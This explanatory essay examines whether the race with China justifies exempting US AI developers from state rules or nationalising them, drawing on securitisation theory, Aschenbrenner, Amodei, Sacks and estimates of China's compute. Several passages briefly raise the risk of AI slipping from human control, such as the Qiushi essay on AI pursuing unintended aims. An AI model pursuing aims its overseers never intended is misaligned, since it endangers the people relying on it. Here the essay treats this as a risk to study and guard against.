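# The national security argument for exempting or nationalising AI developers

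## What does it mean to treat AI as a national security matter?

Treating artificial intelligence (AI) as a national security matter means believing that a country's safety depends on who builds the most capable AI systems, and that the government should therefore treat the companies that build them differently from other companies. The idea has had official standing in the United States since at least 2021, when the bipartisan National Security Commission on AI warned that the country would probably lose its lead in AI to China within a decade unless the government acted. *The National Security Case for Public AI* (Sitaraman and Pascal, 2024) quotes the warning as typical of Washington's security establishment.

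People who accept that AI is a national security matter draw opposite conclusions from what seems to be the same premise, that the US must win the race with China. OpenAI (2025), the maker of ChatGPT, used this premise to argue for exemption. It told the White House that the Chinese Communist Party was "determined to overtake us by 2030" as American companies neared artificial general intelligence, and asked for relief from state AI laws so that rules would not slow those companies. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, used it in 2024 to argue for government control. He concluded that the US government would have to run the decisive project itself because the work was too important to leave to companies.

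### The terms

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that matches or exceeds people at most intellectual work. A single system that could do both a tax lawyer's job and a chip designer's would qualify. Superintelligence is AI far beyond the best people in nearly every field, such as a system that outdid every living physicist and every living general. There is no agreed test for whether either has been achieved, so it is hard to say who is winning a race to build it.

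A frontier developer is a company that builds the most capable models of its day, as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind do in 2026. Above all, such a company has to guard its model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, because anyone who copies them has the model without paying to train it. Weights come up on both sides of the argument. OpenAI wanted American data centres abroad to protect weights from Chinese theft. In September 2025, Senators Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, introduced the *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025*, which would have developers hand their weights, code and training data to the US Energy Department, as Reason (2025) reported.

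A regulatory exemption releases a company from a rule that would otherwise apply to it. In its submission, OpenAI proposed one for companies that joined a voluntary federal partnership, which would protect them from liability and from state rules on the security of frontier models. Much of that protection would come through preemption, in which federal law overrides state law. The House of Representatives passed a ten-year moratorium on state AI regulation in May 2025, but it never became law, as Abiri (2025) notes in *Mutually Assured Deregulation*. In December, the Trump administration issued an executive order, *Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (2025), which opens by tying American leadership in AI to national and economic security. The order targeted the "patchwork" of state rules, as Arroyo (2025) explains in *Trump Signs Executive Order to Preempt State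 AI Laws*. It is doubtful how much an order can do on its own, and OpenAI itself had conceded in a footnote that preemption requires an act of Congress.

Nationalisation is the transfer of a company's ownership or control to the state. Senator Bernie Sanders has proposed partial nationalisation, with a 50 per cent public stake in the large AI companies. In soft nationalisation, the state gains increasing control over a developer that remains privately owned. A mild example is President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI, which used the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law that lets the president direct industry for national defence, to make developers of powerful models share safety-test results with the government. The Cairo Review's *Will Washington and Beijing Nationalize AI Labs?* predicts that officials will first gain the right to see what the companies are building, then a say over what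 they may release, and that the companies' work will eventually merge with that of the military and the intelligence agencies.

Adam Thierer, however, uses "soft" nationalisation to mean that the government takes shares or a cut of the profits. He does so in the R Street Institute's *The United States Must Reject Government Control of Artificial Intelligence*, which reports Sanders's proposal and opposes it. The two usages reflect the difference between ownership and control, and *Soft Nationalization*, an essay on the levers open to the US government, also separates the two. A government that owns a tenth of a company's shares but has no vote makes none of the company's decisions, whereas the power to delay a model's release may give it a great deal of control even if it owns no shares.

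### How an issue becomes a security issue

In international relations, the process by which an issue comes to justify exceptional treatment is called securitisation. Barry Buzan, Ole Wæver and Jaap de Wilde set out the theory in *Security: A New Framework for Analysis* (1998), and Critical Legal Thinking's *Key Concept* (2025) summarises it. A securitising actor, usually someone with authority such as a minister, declares that something faces an urgent threat to its existence. The thing under threat, called the referent object, is most often the state, but it may be an industry, a national identity or an ecosystem. The actor asks for emergency measures that ordinary law and procedure would not allow. An audience, which may be the general public or a smaller group of legislators or officers, then has to accept both the threat and the remedy. Until it does, there has only been a "securitising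 move". Once it does, the issue leaves normal politics and is no longer bound by the usual rules, including public debate and settled procedures.

Buzan and his colleagues took from the philosopher J. L. Austin the idea of a speech act, an utterance that does something rather than describes it, as "I do" does at a wedding. E-IR's *Securitisation Theory*, a textbook chapter, treats President François Hollande's response to the Paris attacks of 13 November 2015 as an example. Hollande declared that France was at war, said the Islamic State group had to be destroyed, and announced border controls and a state of emergency. His speech presented an existential threat, a point of no return, and a way out that broke with normal procedure, which is the form securitisation theorists look for. The attempt at securitisation succeeded, since French forces stepped up their strikes in Syria and gained controversial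 powers at home.

A securitisation succeeds when an audience accepts it, whether or not the threat is real. Audiences can accept a false alarm or ignore a real threat. Far more people die in traffic than in terrorist attacks, yet governments have used terrorism to justify mass surveillance and the suspension of civil rights. Describing a threat as securitised does not imply that the speaker made it up. A scholar who says that Hollande securitised the Islamic State does not deny that its members killed people in Paris. Securitisation theorists study how such a claim affected its audience. Judging whether the audience was right to accept it requires other evidence, which for AI could include evidence about Chinese chips or about how much a state law slows a laboratory down.

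The point applies to critics of the AI industry as well as its supporters. Responsible Statecraft accuses technology companies of using the race with China to resist regulation. That may well be right, but a company can profit from a correct warning, so the accusation doesn't settle whether the claim about the race is true.

Wæver, one of the theory's founders, has said that he prefers "desecuritisation", the return of an issue to normal politics. Some critics answer that certain dangers, including climate change, deserve emergency treatment. The 1998 theory has no test for identifying which dangers do. Floyd's *When Is Securitization Morally Required?* supplies one based on the evidence rather than the speaker's beliefs. Given a just cause, a government may use exceptional measures if they are more likely to succeed than less harmful alternatives. It is obliged to use them only after it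 has tried such alternatives and they have failed. By that standard, OpenAI could hardly have shown in 2025 that the government had a duty to grant it exceptional relief, because the 781 state bills it wanted relief from had only been proposed. It might still have shown that relief was permissible.

### Speakers, audiences and measures in the case of AI

AI companies have readily described AI as a national security matter. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, wrote in the *Washington Post* in July 2024 that the future of AI would belong either to the United States and its allies or to authoritarians, and that "there is no third option". Officials say much the same. The preamble to the White House's AI plan of July 2025 quotes President Trump calling unchallenged technological dominance a "national security imperative", according to the Washington Examiner's *Trump rolls out 'Winning the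 AI Race' action plan*. In a speech reported by NOTUS, he described forfeiting the race as the greatest threat. Some researchers, and some of the same chief executives, have also warned that AI could endanger humanity as a whole. In that warning, the referent object is the species and the threat is the technology, whoever owns it.

A company may not qualify as a securitising actor. Critical Legal Thinking counts economic elites among those with the standing to declare something a security threat. E-IR separates out "functional actors", who shape the debate but lack the power to lift an issue out of normal politics. OpenAI fits that description rather well, because it cannot suspend a statute and needs an official to take up its claim and an audience to accept it.

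The audiences' responses have been mixed. Congress declined to enact the moratorium on state AI laws, and Trump turned to an executive order. State legislators, who answer to many of the same voters, kept writing AI bills, and California enacted significant rules in the autumn of 2025. Courts are also an audience, because a judge may have to decide whether a national security claim outweighs a copyright, a contract or a state's right to legislate. *High vs. Low AGI* (2025) gives a reason to expect acceptance, since people have no experience of their own to contradict an abstract threat. Its examples of success include visa limits on Chinese AI researchers. This reasoning seems plausible for measures that mainly burden foreigners, but the moratorium would have taken powers from American states, and it failed. The theory gives little guidance on whose acceptance counts when audiences disagree.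 *The Audience in Securitization Theory* identifies the audience as the part of the theory that most needs further work.

The proposed measures vary just as much. Those who use the argument to seek exemptions want preemption, protection from liability, and freedom to train models on copyrighted material. Those who use it to seek government control want compulsory reporting, access to models before release, and partial or full public ownership. The AI Now Institute's *AI Arms Race 2.0* also describes subsidies, direct investment and export controls, which governments use to promote the leading companies without freeing them from rules or taking them over.

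Securitisation theory does not predict which of these a successful alarm will produce. *From Abstract Threats to Institutional Realities* (2026) uses the differing institutions of the United States, the European Union and China to explain why their rhetoric about AI has converged while their practice has not. Part of the reason must also be which threat the speaker names. If the threat is China developing advanced AI first, rules that slow American companies look like the obstacle, but if it is a stolen model or an unaccountable company, the company itself looks like the problem.

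### Military use, danger and being first

People who invoke national security often conflate three claims: that AI has military uses, that AI is dangerous, and that their own country must have the best AI first. Sitaraman and Pascal list claims similar to all three as separate reasons why AI matters to security. The distinction is important because none of the three entails the others and they support different policies.

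Few people dispute that AI has military uses; armed forces have used it in Ukraine and Gaza. These uses are a reason to buy AI for the armed forces. They also explain why the terms of sale can become a matter of state, as they did in early 2026 when the Pentagon fell out with Anthropic over the company's limits on military use. But they don't justify exempting a developer's civilian business from state law. A manufacturer that sells lorries to the army still has to fit working brakes to the ones it sells to everybody else. An army can also benefit from AI without having the best AI in the world.

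Whether AI is dangerous does not depend on China. Anthropic acted on the claim that it is in 2026, when it held back its Mythos model from general release because of the model's skill at finding weaknesses in software, and gave access only to selected organisations. The claim seems to favour regulation and, if the danger is grave enough, government control. Hawley and Blumenthal's bill would have the Energy Department draw up options "including potential nationalization". The clause that Congress.wiki reproduces gives the purpose as preventing or managing the development of superintelligence, and does not mention developing it before a rival. Ackerman's October 2026 article, *We Need to Nationalize the AI Companies*, also argues from danger, calling AI a weapon of mass destruction that oligarchs should not hold. A fair part of the support for nationalisation therefore does not rest on the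 race with China. This partly resolves the puzzle of how the race can be used to argue both for exempting developers and for nationalising them, but the puzzle remains for people like Aschenbrenner, who do cite the race as a reason for government control.

Only the claim that one's own country must be first gives a reason for exemption, and its proponents must also show that a lead would last, that the rules in question slow developers down, and that the speed gained is worth more than the safety lost. Abiri rejects all of these premises and calls the policy based on them the "Regulation Sacrifice".

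The Cairo Review's essay faults Anthropic for merging the case for strong safety rules with the case for an American lead over China. The two arguments can work against each other. When an American company argues convincingly that its models could do catastrophic harm, it strengthens the case for American controls on China, but it also gives Beijing more reason to regard the company as part of a US security project. Each government then has more reason to tie its own developers more closely to the state.

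Accepting that AI matters to security on all these counts does not settle whether to exempt its developers or nationalise them. Sitaraman and Pascal accept it and recommend neither. They want the government to build its own computing facilities and models alongside the private ones, and to regulate the private industry like a public utility, because they argue that dependence on a few lightly regulated national champions is itself a security risk.

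Exemption and control can also be combined. OpenAI proposed a limited version of this when it offered the government access to its knowledge and models in exchange for relief from state law. The Trump administration has pursued both on a larger scale. By June 2026, six months after the order against state AI laws, senior officials had reportedly held preliminary talks with companies including OpenAI and Anthropic about taking shares in them or a part of their profits.

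## How does the argument get from an AGI race to special treatment?

An AGI race is the claimed contest between states, or between their companies, to build AGI first. A government that believes in such a race could respond by funding its developers, regulating them, buying them or leaving them alone. To get from the race to special treatment takes four premises, which advocates seldom state together:

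1. AGI gives whoever builds it first a decisive advantage, meaning a lead so large that no rival could resist or catch up.
2. A hostile rival could build it first.
3. Ordinary treatment of the developers would cost the leader its lead.
4. The proposed special treatment would protect the lead at an acceptable cost.

If all four hold, the government should adopt the measure. But "ordinary treatment" means both that a developer obeys the same laws as other companies and that private owners control it. People who want exemptions blame the laws, while those who want government control blame private ownership.

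| | Case for exemption | Case for government control |
|---|---|---|
| What would cost the lead | Rules that slow the leading companies | Private companies that leak secrets, answer to investors and cannot be trusted with such power |
| What would protect it | Release from those rules | State direction or ownership |
| The price | Less protection from the harms the rules address | More power in the hands of the state |

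Both conclusions depend on the first two premises. If AGI brought its first builder a few years of high profits but no lasting power, or if no hostile state could come close to building it, a government could not use the race to justify either exemption or control. Evidence that rules delay developers very little would defeat only the case for exemption, while evidence that companies can guard their secrets as well as a government can would badly weaken only the case for control. A company could also suffer both kinds of loss, with regulation taking one month off its lead and espionage taking six. An advocate of exemption therefore has to show that the delay from rules is large enough to matter beside the other losses.

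### Why being first would matter

The most detailed case for the first two premises is in *Situational Awareness*, a book-length series of essays Aschenbrenner published in June 2024. He expects AGI to automate AI research, making in months the progress that took people years. This acceleration, the "intelligence explosion", would produce superintelligence soon after AGI. A country with billions of artificial scientists could then complete decades of weapons development in a few years.

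Aschenbrenner illustrates such a gap with the Gulf War of 1991. Iraq had the world's fourth-largest army, but an American-led coalition with technology some 20 to 30 years ahead destroyed it in a 100-hour ground war. The coalition lost 292 soldiers, while Iraq lost 20,000 to 50,000. Aschenbrenner thinks a lead of one to three years in superintelligence could be just as decisive, and that a few months might be enough if the intelligence explosion were fast. He thinks the leader might even be able to destroy a rival's nuclear weapons before anyone could launch them.

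But Iraq had no nuclear weapons, and the coalition's advantage was already built into its tanks and aircraft. Aschenbrenner still has to show how a year's lead in software would become a generation's lead in equipment, which depends on how quickly factories can build and armies can adopt what the AI designs. He acknowledges that unknown frictions could slow this down, but doesn't think they would save the country that was behind.

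Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, holds a similar view. In *Policy on the AI Exponential* (June 2026), he imagines a data centre that does the work of 100 million geniuses. A government might assign 10 million of them to military strategy and another 10 million to making drones. He says a country three years behind could resemble medieval swordsmen facing Second World War marines. In *The Adolescence of Technology* (January 2026), he explains that a country that falls behind might never catch up, because each generation of AI can help build the next and so may keep widening the leader's advantage.

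Aschenbrenner and Amodei differ over how China could win. Aschenbrenner thought American companies were well ahead in 2024, but that China could catch up by stealing their methods and building larger data centres, since it had added roughly as much generating capacity in a decade as the United States has in total. Amodei puts more weight on chips. He believes China is several years behind in making advanced chips in quantity and that the critical period will probably fall within those years, so he thinks refusing to sell them to China is perhaps the most important step available. In both accounts, the United States would lose its lead largely by letting secrets or chips reach China. Aschenbrenner gives regulation a smaller role, mainly blaming it for the decade that American power projects spend waiting for permits.

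### The case for exemption

In August 2026, David Sacks, formerly President Trump's "AI czar", argued against a proposal by Anthropic's Dario Amodei to regulate frontier models on the pattern of the Federal Aviation Administration, which certifies aircraft. Sacks called it "a DMV for AI", after the state offices that license American drivers and are notorious for their queues. He predicted that models would wait in line for approval and that this would "handicap the U.S. relative to China", which would not adopt the same constraints (Kahn, 2026, *David Sacks says Anthropic's Dario Amodei wants a 'DMV for AI'*).

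A rule that delayed both countries equally would not change the lead, so Sacks's argument depends on his claim about China as much as on his claim about queues. Kahn disputes the claim about China, pointing out that some Chinese AI laws, such as those on identifying AI-generated content, are stricter than American ones. This only partly answers Sacks, because a labelling law may do little to delay the training of a frontier model.

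Kahn makes a better point when he suggests that the government could exempt only the models that developers build for national security, although he thinks even that is probably unwise. The premise that rules would make a country lose its lead justifies relief only from rules that delay the models on which the race depends. A law on the use of AI in hiring, for example, would seldom hold up the training of the next model. To justify a general exemption, an advocate would have to show that such laws slow the developer as a whole, perhaps by using up its money or driving away its customers.

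### The case for control

In *IV. The Project*, the chapter of *Situational Awareness* on government control, Aschenbrenner says that the threat of theft is almost enough on its own to make a government project necessary. Another chapter says that thousands of AI company employees had access to the most important secrets, with almost no background checks. He wanted isolated data centres secured like military bases, intensive staff vetting, and the threat of prison for leakers. He cites an unnamed security expert who estimated that China could probably steal the model weights if it made them its top priority, even after a private crash programme to improve security.

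A company that knew all this might still do too little about it. Suppose tight security slows research by 10 per cent. The company that adopts it falls behind its American competitors, while most of the benefit goes to the country. Aschenbrenner calls this a tragedy of the commons, and it is the best part of his case because it doesn't depend on executives being careless or unpatriotic. It shows that somebody should impose tight security on all the companies at once, but a regulator could do that. To justify a government project, he also has to show that a privately run company could not reach the necessary standard even under orders.

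His other reasons concern incentives and power. He thinks companies competing for customers may rush through the intelligence explosion when they should pause, and that regulation would be too slow for a year in which the situation changed every week. He also fears that a chief executive who controlled superintelligence could overthrow the government. He would rather place superintelligence under the courts, Congress and the military chain of command, which have restrained the use of force for centuries. He says the special governance arrangements of AI companies collapsed at their first test, apparently referring to the OpenAI board's failed attempt to dismiss Sam Altman in 2023. The fear that a chief executive could seize power would be just as reasonable without competition from China. Aschenbrenner admits he isn't confident that a government project would be competent, but he trusts the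 alternative less.

The chapter is also a forecast, and Aschenbrenner calls his main claim descriptive. He expected some form of government AGI project by 2027 or 2028, though not necessarily literal nationalisation. The companies might agree, more or less voluntarily, to merge their efforts in a joint venture and work with the Pentagon much as Boeing and Lockheed Martin do, with a few hundred core researchers at a secure site. The forecast doesn't show that such a project would be desirable, but it does support starting early, because if the project is coming anyway, the government would have longer to prepare.

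Kannegieter (2024), in *AI Timelines and National Security*, objected that Aschenbrenner's date for AGI rested on assumptions that needed more scrutiny. His date for the government project has not yet arrived. Aschenbrenner expected the mood in Washington to darken around 2026 or 2027, and it has. In *MAGA hates AI, but Trump agrees with Bernie*, Lichtenberg (2026) reports that Trump signed an order in June 2026 asking developers to submit advanced models for a voluntary 30-day review, and spoke favourably of the public ownership stakes his officials had been discussing. Alex Karp, who runs the defence software company Palantir, warned other executives that the push to nationalise their companies had momentum. But the pressure Lichtenberg describes came mostly from anger about jobs, copyright and the power of a few technologists, whereas Aschenbrenner had thought the discovery of Chinese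 spies in the laboratories was fairly likely to be a major trigger. The companies have not merged and still compete.

### Contracts and chip controls

The Manhattan Project, the secret American programme that built the first atomic bombs, is the usual model for a state-run AGI effort. In November 2024, the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, made a "Manhattan Project-like program" to acquire AGI the first of the key recommendations in its *2024 Report to Congress*. All 12 commissioners approved the report. They asked for multiyear contracts and funding for leading AI, cloud and data-centre companies, and for a "DX rating", the highest priority under the rules that put defence orders ahead of other customers' orders. They did not recommend taking over any company.

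Michael Kuiken, the commissioner who proposed the idea, told Axios (2025) that the original Manhattan Project and the Apollo programme had also worked through contracts with industry. He defended the premise about China by saying that the United States should assume China's progress could surprise it at any time, rather than wait for its intelligence agencies to report that progress. Planning on that assumption may be prudent, but it is poor support for the claim that China could win, because a lack of evidence would never count against it. When Axios asked about the danger of humans losing control of AGI, Kuiken acknowledged risks but said he would rather the American government had the capability than the Chinese one. His answer assumes that whichever government builds AGI will be able to control it.

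The commission also left the goal unclear. It defined AGI as systems at least as good as people in every cognitive domain, but added that they would surpass the sharpest human minds at every task, which is closer to superintelligence. Congress could therefore fund such a programme for years without knowing whether it had succeeded.

Amodei accepts that AI could be decisive and that China could win, but rejects both exemption and nationalisation. In his June essay, he calls for a coalition of democracies that share chips and chip-making equipment with one another and deny them to adversaries. At home, he wants outside testers to check the most powerful models for four dangers: cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated AI research that could speed up the others. The government could block any model that failed, and developers would have to protect their model weights.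 He doesn't think AI can safely be left entirely to either companies or governments. He supports arming democracies with AI, for instance, but would forbid them to use it for domestic mass surveillance or propaganda.

His position casts doubt on the fourth premise. A measure's drawbacks are hard to justify if a less harmful measure would protect the lead equally well. If chip controls would provide most of that protection, advocates of exemption and of nationalisation both have to explain what their measure would add. They could reply that chip controls don't stop spies from copying weights and that mandatory testing takes time.

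### An example with invented numbers

A simple sum shows how rules and theft compare:

Effective lead = initial lead − delay from rules − time a rival saves by theft

All the numbers below are invented, and all are in months.

| Invented case | Initial lead | Delay from rules | Saved by theft | Effective lead | If all rules went | If all theft stopped |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leaky companies | 8 | 1 | 6 | 1 | 2 | 7 |
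| Slow regulators | 8 | 6 | 1 | 1 | 7 | 2 |
| Long lead | 30 | 1 | 6 | 23 | 24 | 29 |

If companies are leaky, a complete exemption adds one month to the lead and perfect security adds six. Security would be the better choice even if it slowed research by two months, since the lead would be five months. If regulators are slow, exemption adds six months and security only one. Someone who thinks American companies have the long lead might reasonably choose neither, unless 23 months was too short for some purpose.

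In practice, the terms affect one another, because some rules reduce theft. If a security rule slows development by one month but prevents theft that would cut the lead by four, it adds three months to the lead, and a blanket exemption would lose that gain. An article in War on the Rocks makes the related argument that the light-touch approach of the Trump administration's AI plan ignores how exposed American research is to espionage and sabotage.

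Subtracting months from the lead also understates the damage from the worst kind of theft. A rival that copies the finished weights wipes out the lead, whether it was eight months or thirty. The rival also benefits from any speed the leader gained from an exemption. Aschenbrenner would therefore accept slower research in return for security. He argues in *Situational Awareness* that keeping a lead at 90 per cent of full speed is better than having China steal all of it.

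Government control would not eliminate theft either. *America's Superintelligence Project* (2025) says foreign powers have probably already penetrated the companies, and warns that a national project built from existing components could bring Chinese sabotage into its own data centres. Moving the supply chains to the United States would take years. A rival can also learn from a model without breaking in, by training its own system on the answers the model gives to customers. The House Homeland Security Committee (2026) found in a joint report that much of China's apparent progress rests on capabilities extracted from American models. Guards and security clearances would not prevent this kind of extraction unless the government also restricted who could use the models.

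Another problem is that the calculation counts all delay as a loss. Aschenbrenner values a lead partly because it gives the leader time to slow down. In *Situational Awareness*, he suggests that the United States might have to slow down for six months during the intelligence explosion to make sure its systems were safe, which a country only two months ahead would not dare to do. If a rule makes a developer use one month of its lead for useful safety tests, that month serves one of the purposes of having a lead. Advocates of exemption can object that a particular test is useless or takes too long, but the delay alone doesn't show that the test isn't worthwhile.

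### Comparing AI to nuclear weapons

When AI companies compare their products to nuclear weapons, they support the first premise, that AGI would be decisive. Amodei has likened selling chips to China to selling nuclear weapons to North Korea. In his June essay, he described AI as "like nuclear weapons, but potentially even more so". The comparison helps his case for export controls, because a ban on selling an ordinary product would look like protectionism.

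But it also strengthens the case for nationalising his company. Aschenbrenner notes in *Situational Awareness* that American companies may make parts for nuclear weapons, but the government never lets them possess an assembled one. He finds it absurd that the government would let a start-up develop superintelligence, and asks readers to imagine Uber improvising the atomic bomb. Anyone who accepts the comparison has to explain why private companies should own superintelligence when they can't own nuclear weapons.

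In June 2026, Sacks responded to Sanders's bill for partial nationalisation by complaining about the effects of such talk, blaming chief executives who had dwelt on AI's risks without explaining its benefits. Altman and Amodei had begun to retract their predictions of massive job losses, he wrote, but had already damaged public trust. "I could almost support the Sanders proposal as a stupidity tax," he added, in a post that Ma (2026) reports in *Former AI czar calls Sanders' proposal for government equity a 'stupidity tax'*. Although his example was job losses rather than bombs, the same reasoning applies, because a company that tells the public its product is a menace gives the public a reason to take control of it.

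Sacks nevertheless opposed the bill. He warned that nationalisation would fuse corporate and government power, and that America would not have won the race if it beat China but ended up with a Chinese-style social credit system. He objects to the fourth premise because he thinks even a real lead would not be worth securing in that way.

The nuclear comparison can support licensing instead of state ownership. The American government keeps the warheads, but private companies run nuclear power stations under licence, so someone who thinks a frontier model is more like a reactor than a warhead can accept the comparison and ask only for licences. Kahn adds that the United States won the Cold War while regulating nuclear material fairly strictly. In *The Manhattan Project Mindset*, Gibbons (2026) argues that nuclear analogies are misdirecting AI policy. Amodei prefers, for now, to model domestic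 regulation on that of aircraft, cars and medicines. But he allows that the most powerful systems may soon look more like weaponisable nuclear material, and that governments may then need more aggressive measures.

The companies say they speak this way because the dangers are real and people should know about them. Amodei calls it his duty to be open about the risks, and sees the resulting public concern as democratic accountability. Anthropic has also said that it must be honest because the stakes are so high. Sacks suspects regulatory capture, in which a company frightens the government into adopting rules that only it can easily meet. Amodei replied in August that many of the rules Anthropic had supported exempted smaller companies or less capable models. He blamed the public's distrust on the industry's failure to deliver the benefits it had promised, not on its warnings. If Anthropic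 wanted regulation that suited it, it took a considerable risk by comparing its product to a weapon that no company may own, though it may have misjudged how far the public would take the comparison.

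## Is there an AGI race, and would winning it be decisive?

The cases for exemption and for government control both assume that a hostile rival could build AGI first, and that doing so would give it a decisive advantage. The US government talks as though both were settled. The front page of its website, *America's Super Intelligence Initiatives*, reads "America is in a race for Super Intelligence. We intend to win it." According to the White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026), President Trump signed an order in September 2026 to replace the term "artificial intelligence". But the website also uses the new term, "Super Intelligence", for school competitions and data-centre permits, so the wording is poor evidence that the government is trying to build superintelligence.

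### How far behind is China?

China is a long way behind in computing power. The research group Epoch AI estimates that Huawei's data centre at Horinger in Inner Mongolia, one of the largest in China, has about 7 per cent of the capacity of the world's largest, SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee. *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap* (Cottier and Bye, 2026) explains that Epoch counted the cooling units visible in satellite images, worked out how much power the buildings could use, and inferred from Huawei's sales which chips were inside. Epoch put the total at the equivalent of 81,000 Nvidia H100 chips, a common unit for such comparisons, with a 90 per cent confidence interval of 36,000 to 141,000. Epoch AI's directory entry *Huawei Horinger* projects a capacity of 141,000 H100 equivalents for early 2028.

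A comparison of two sites doesn't show how much computing power each country has. Cottier and Bye think two other Chinese sites probably match Horinger or slightly exceed it. Chinese companies also rent computing power abroad, which satellite images of China can't show. ServerNews' *Китай обходит санкции США через облака* (2026), a Russian report that relays the South China Morning Post, puts the rented capacity at about 1 million H100-equivalents in 2026, rising to 2.8 million by the end of 2027. That is about 12 times Horinger's capacity and nearly as much as Colossus 2's. However, Washington could cut off access to rented chips far more easily than to chips in Inner Mongolia.

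The unit probably overstates China's computing power. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* explains that it compares chips by their peak operations per second. Chips seldom reach that peak in real work, and Epoch AI's *Why China isn't about to leap ahead of the West on compute* describes the software for Chinese chips as bug-prone, poorly documented and unstable.

There is a similar gap in chip production. In *How far behind Nvidia is Huawei?*, Somala and Bye (2026) expect Huawei to produce roughly one twenty-fifth as much total computing power as Nvidia. Huawei is particularly short of high-bandwidth memory, which feeds data to the processor. Epoch AI expects Nvidia to have 73 times as much usable memory as Huawei in 2026 and 11 times as much in 2028, but it expects Nvidia's advantage in computing power per gigabyte of memory to grow from nearly three times to nine over the same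 period. Even if Huawei smuggled in ten times its domestic supply of memory in 2028, it would reach only about 11 per cent of Nvidia's output.

However, production figures leave out imports. According to the Council on Foreign Relations' *China's AI Chip Deficit*, exporting three million Nvidia H200 chips to China in 2026 would provide more computing power than China could produce domestically until 2028 or 2029 at the earliest. China has an advantage in electricity, and *China's electricity advantage in the AI race* (Yew and Wen, 2026) describes a power build-out that could help it narrow the gap. But more power stations don't help much while chips are scarce.

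China appears to have enough machines to train a first-rate model. In December, one of Anthropic's founders disclosed that most of the Claude models it released in 2026 each took fewer than 10²⁶ operations to train, according to the Chinese technology outlet 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026). If each H100-equivalent at Horinger manages 400 trillion useful operations a second, about 40 per cent of its peak, the site could perform 10²⁶ operations in about five weeks, or in ten weeks at half that efficiency. China's shortage matters more for the experiments researchers use to decide what to train, and for running millions of copies of the finished model, as Amodei's imagined data centre of 100 million geniuses would require.

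Estimates of the lead in models are rougher. The technology commentator Parekh (2026), in *AI: China's Growing US Tech Eclipse*, puts the American lead at nine months, up from between three and six. He says China had stayed closer by using smuggled chips, renting chips abroad and training on the outputs of American models, and that Washington and the American companies moved against all three in November. A lead measured on public models is weak evidence about the lead in unreleased ones. Anthropic's chart in December included three internal models, the newest of which was markedly more capable than its best public model. Without the same figures from Chinese companies, outsiders can't tell whether the gap between unreleased models is larger or smaller than the gap between public ones.

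China could still build AGI first, but on the evidence of late 2026 it would probably have to steal an American model, find a much better method, or keep going while the Americans stopped. That possibility is a better argument for security and chip controls than for relief from rules.

### What is China trying to build?

A country can also lag because it has a different goal. China's main AI policy focuses on use. The "AI Plus" plan, which the State Council issued in August 2025, aims for adoption of AI agents and smart devices to exceed 70 per cent by 2027 and 90 per cent by 2030. A government that expected one laboratory to decide the balance of power would have little reason to judge itself by how many factories and hospitals used AI. Chinese technology leaders were tempering expectations in January 2026, according to eWeek's *China's AI Industry Confronts Compute Gap With US* (2026).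 In September, Parekh concluded that China "pragmatically ships" rather than writing essays like those in which American laboratory leaders warn of losing control of AI.

Those who think China is racing can point to the government's 2017 plan, which set the goal of becoming the world's main centre of AI innovation by 2030, and to what Chinese companies now say. Zhipu wants its next model to be "fully self-training", and Tencent's chief AI scientist calls recursive self-improvement, in which AI builds better AI, "a very plain idea". jacquesthibs (2026) reports both remarks in *Trump on superintelligence*. His impression is that Chinese companies believe in AGI but not yet in superintelligence. That distinction may be fragile, because a company that automates its own research to get a better product could reach superintelligence without planning to. The Chinese state also has ample means to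 direct such a company.

In November 2026, *Qiushi*, the Communist Party's theory journal, published an essay on the dangers of an "intelligence explosion" (the Chinese term can also be translated more loosely as "intelligence burst"). According to jacquesthibs's summary, the essay warned that AI might come to pursue aims people never intended and put humanity's survival at risk. Matt Sheehan, who studies Chinese AI policy at the Carnegie Endowment, said no outlet of such authority had used stronger language about existential risk. The essay did not call for slowing down, and some readers took it as the journal's own view rather than a change of policy.

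Each side can cite the essay as evidence. It suggests that people close to the leadership take loss of control seriously, which makes an agreement more plausible. Days later, after meeting Xi Jinping, Trump said the two had agreed to "joint guardrails" on AI, though China's own record of the meeting gave little more detail. But anyone who fears an intelligence explosion must believe one is possible, and a government that believes this has more reason to want its own. The essay weakens the claim that Beijing doesn't take superintelligence seriously, but it doesn't show that Beijing is racing to build it.

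The clearest race may be between American companies. When Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic in September 2026, he wrote a post accusing it and OpenAI of "racing straight to self-improving superintelligence" (reproduced in Smith, 2026, *Two missing pieces in the AI safety discussion*). A rule that bound both companies equally would not put either behind the other, so this race gives no reason to exempt them.

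### The missile gap

American officials have misjudged a rival before. In August 1957 the Soviet Union tested an intercontinental missile, and in October it launched Sputnik, the first satellite. American intelligence agencies then estimated that the Soviet Union could have 500 such missiles in the early 1960s. Nikita Khrushchev encouraged American fears by boasting about Soviet production, and John F. Kennedy campaigned on the "missile gap" in 1960. In September 1961, after spy satellites had photographed the likely launch sites, a new estimate put the number of Soviet launchers at 10 to 25. The true number was apparently four, and the United States had far more. The Kennedy administration still built a force of 1,000 Minuteman missiles.

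The analysts were right that the Soviet missile worked, but wrong to infer from this how many Moscow would build. Concluding from good Chinese models that China has a crash programme for AGI is a similar inference. Analysts can also underestimate a rival. In July 1949, the CIA thought mid-1953 the most probable date for the first Soviet atomic bomb, and the Soviet Union tested one the following month. Satellites ended the belief in a missile gap because launch sites are large and hard to hide. Epoch's images of Horinger provide similar evidence about chips, but images can't show whether a developer has found a better training method.

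### Would a lead be decisive?

The belief that a short lead could be decisive depends on AI progress accelerating. Suppose the leader is nine months ahead and both countries progress at the same rate. If capability, however measured, doubles every year, the leader's systems are about 1.7 times as capable as its rival's. If AI speeds up research until capability doubles every month, a nine-month lead makes them 512 times as capable. Aschenbrenner and Amodei rely on this reasoning when they imagine one side fighting with weapons from a later era.

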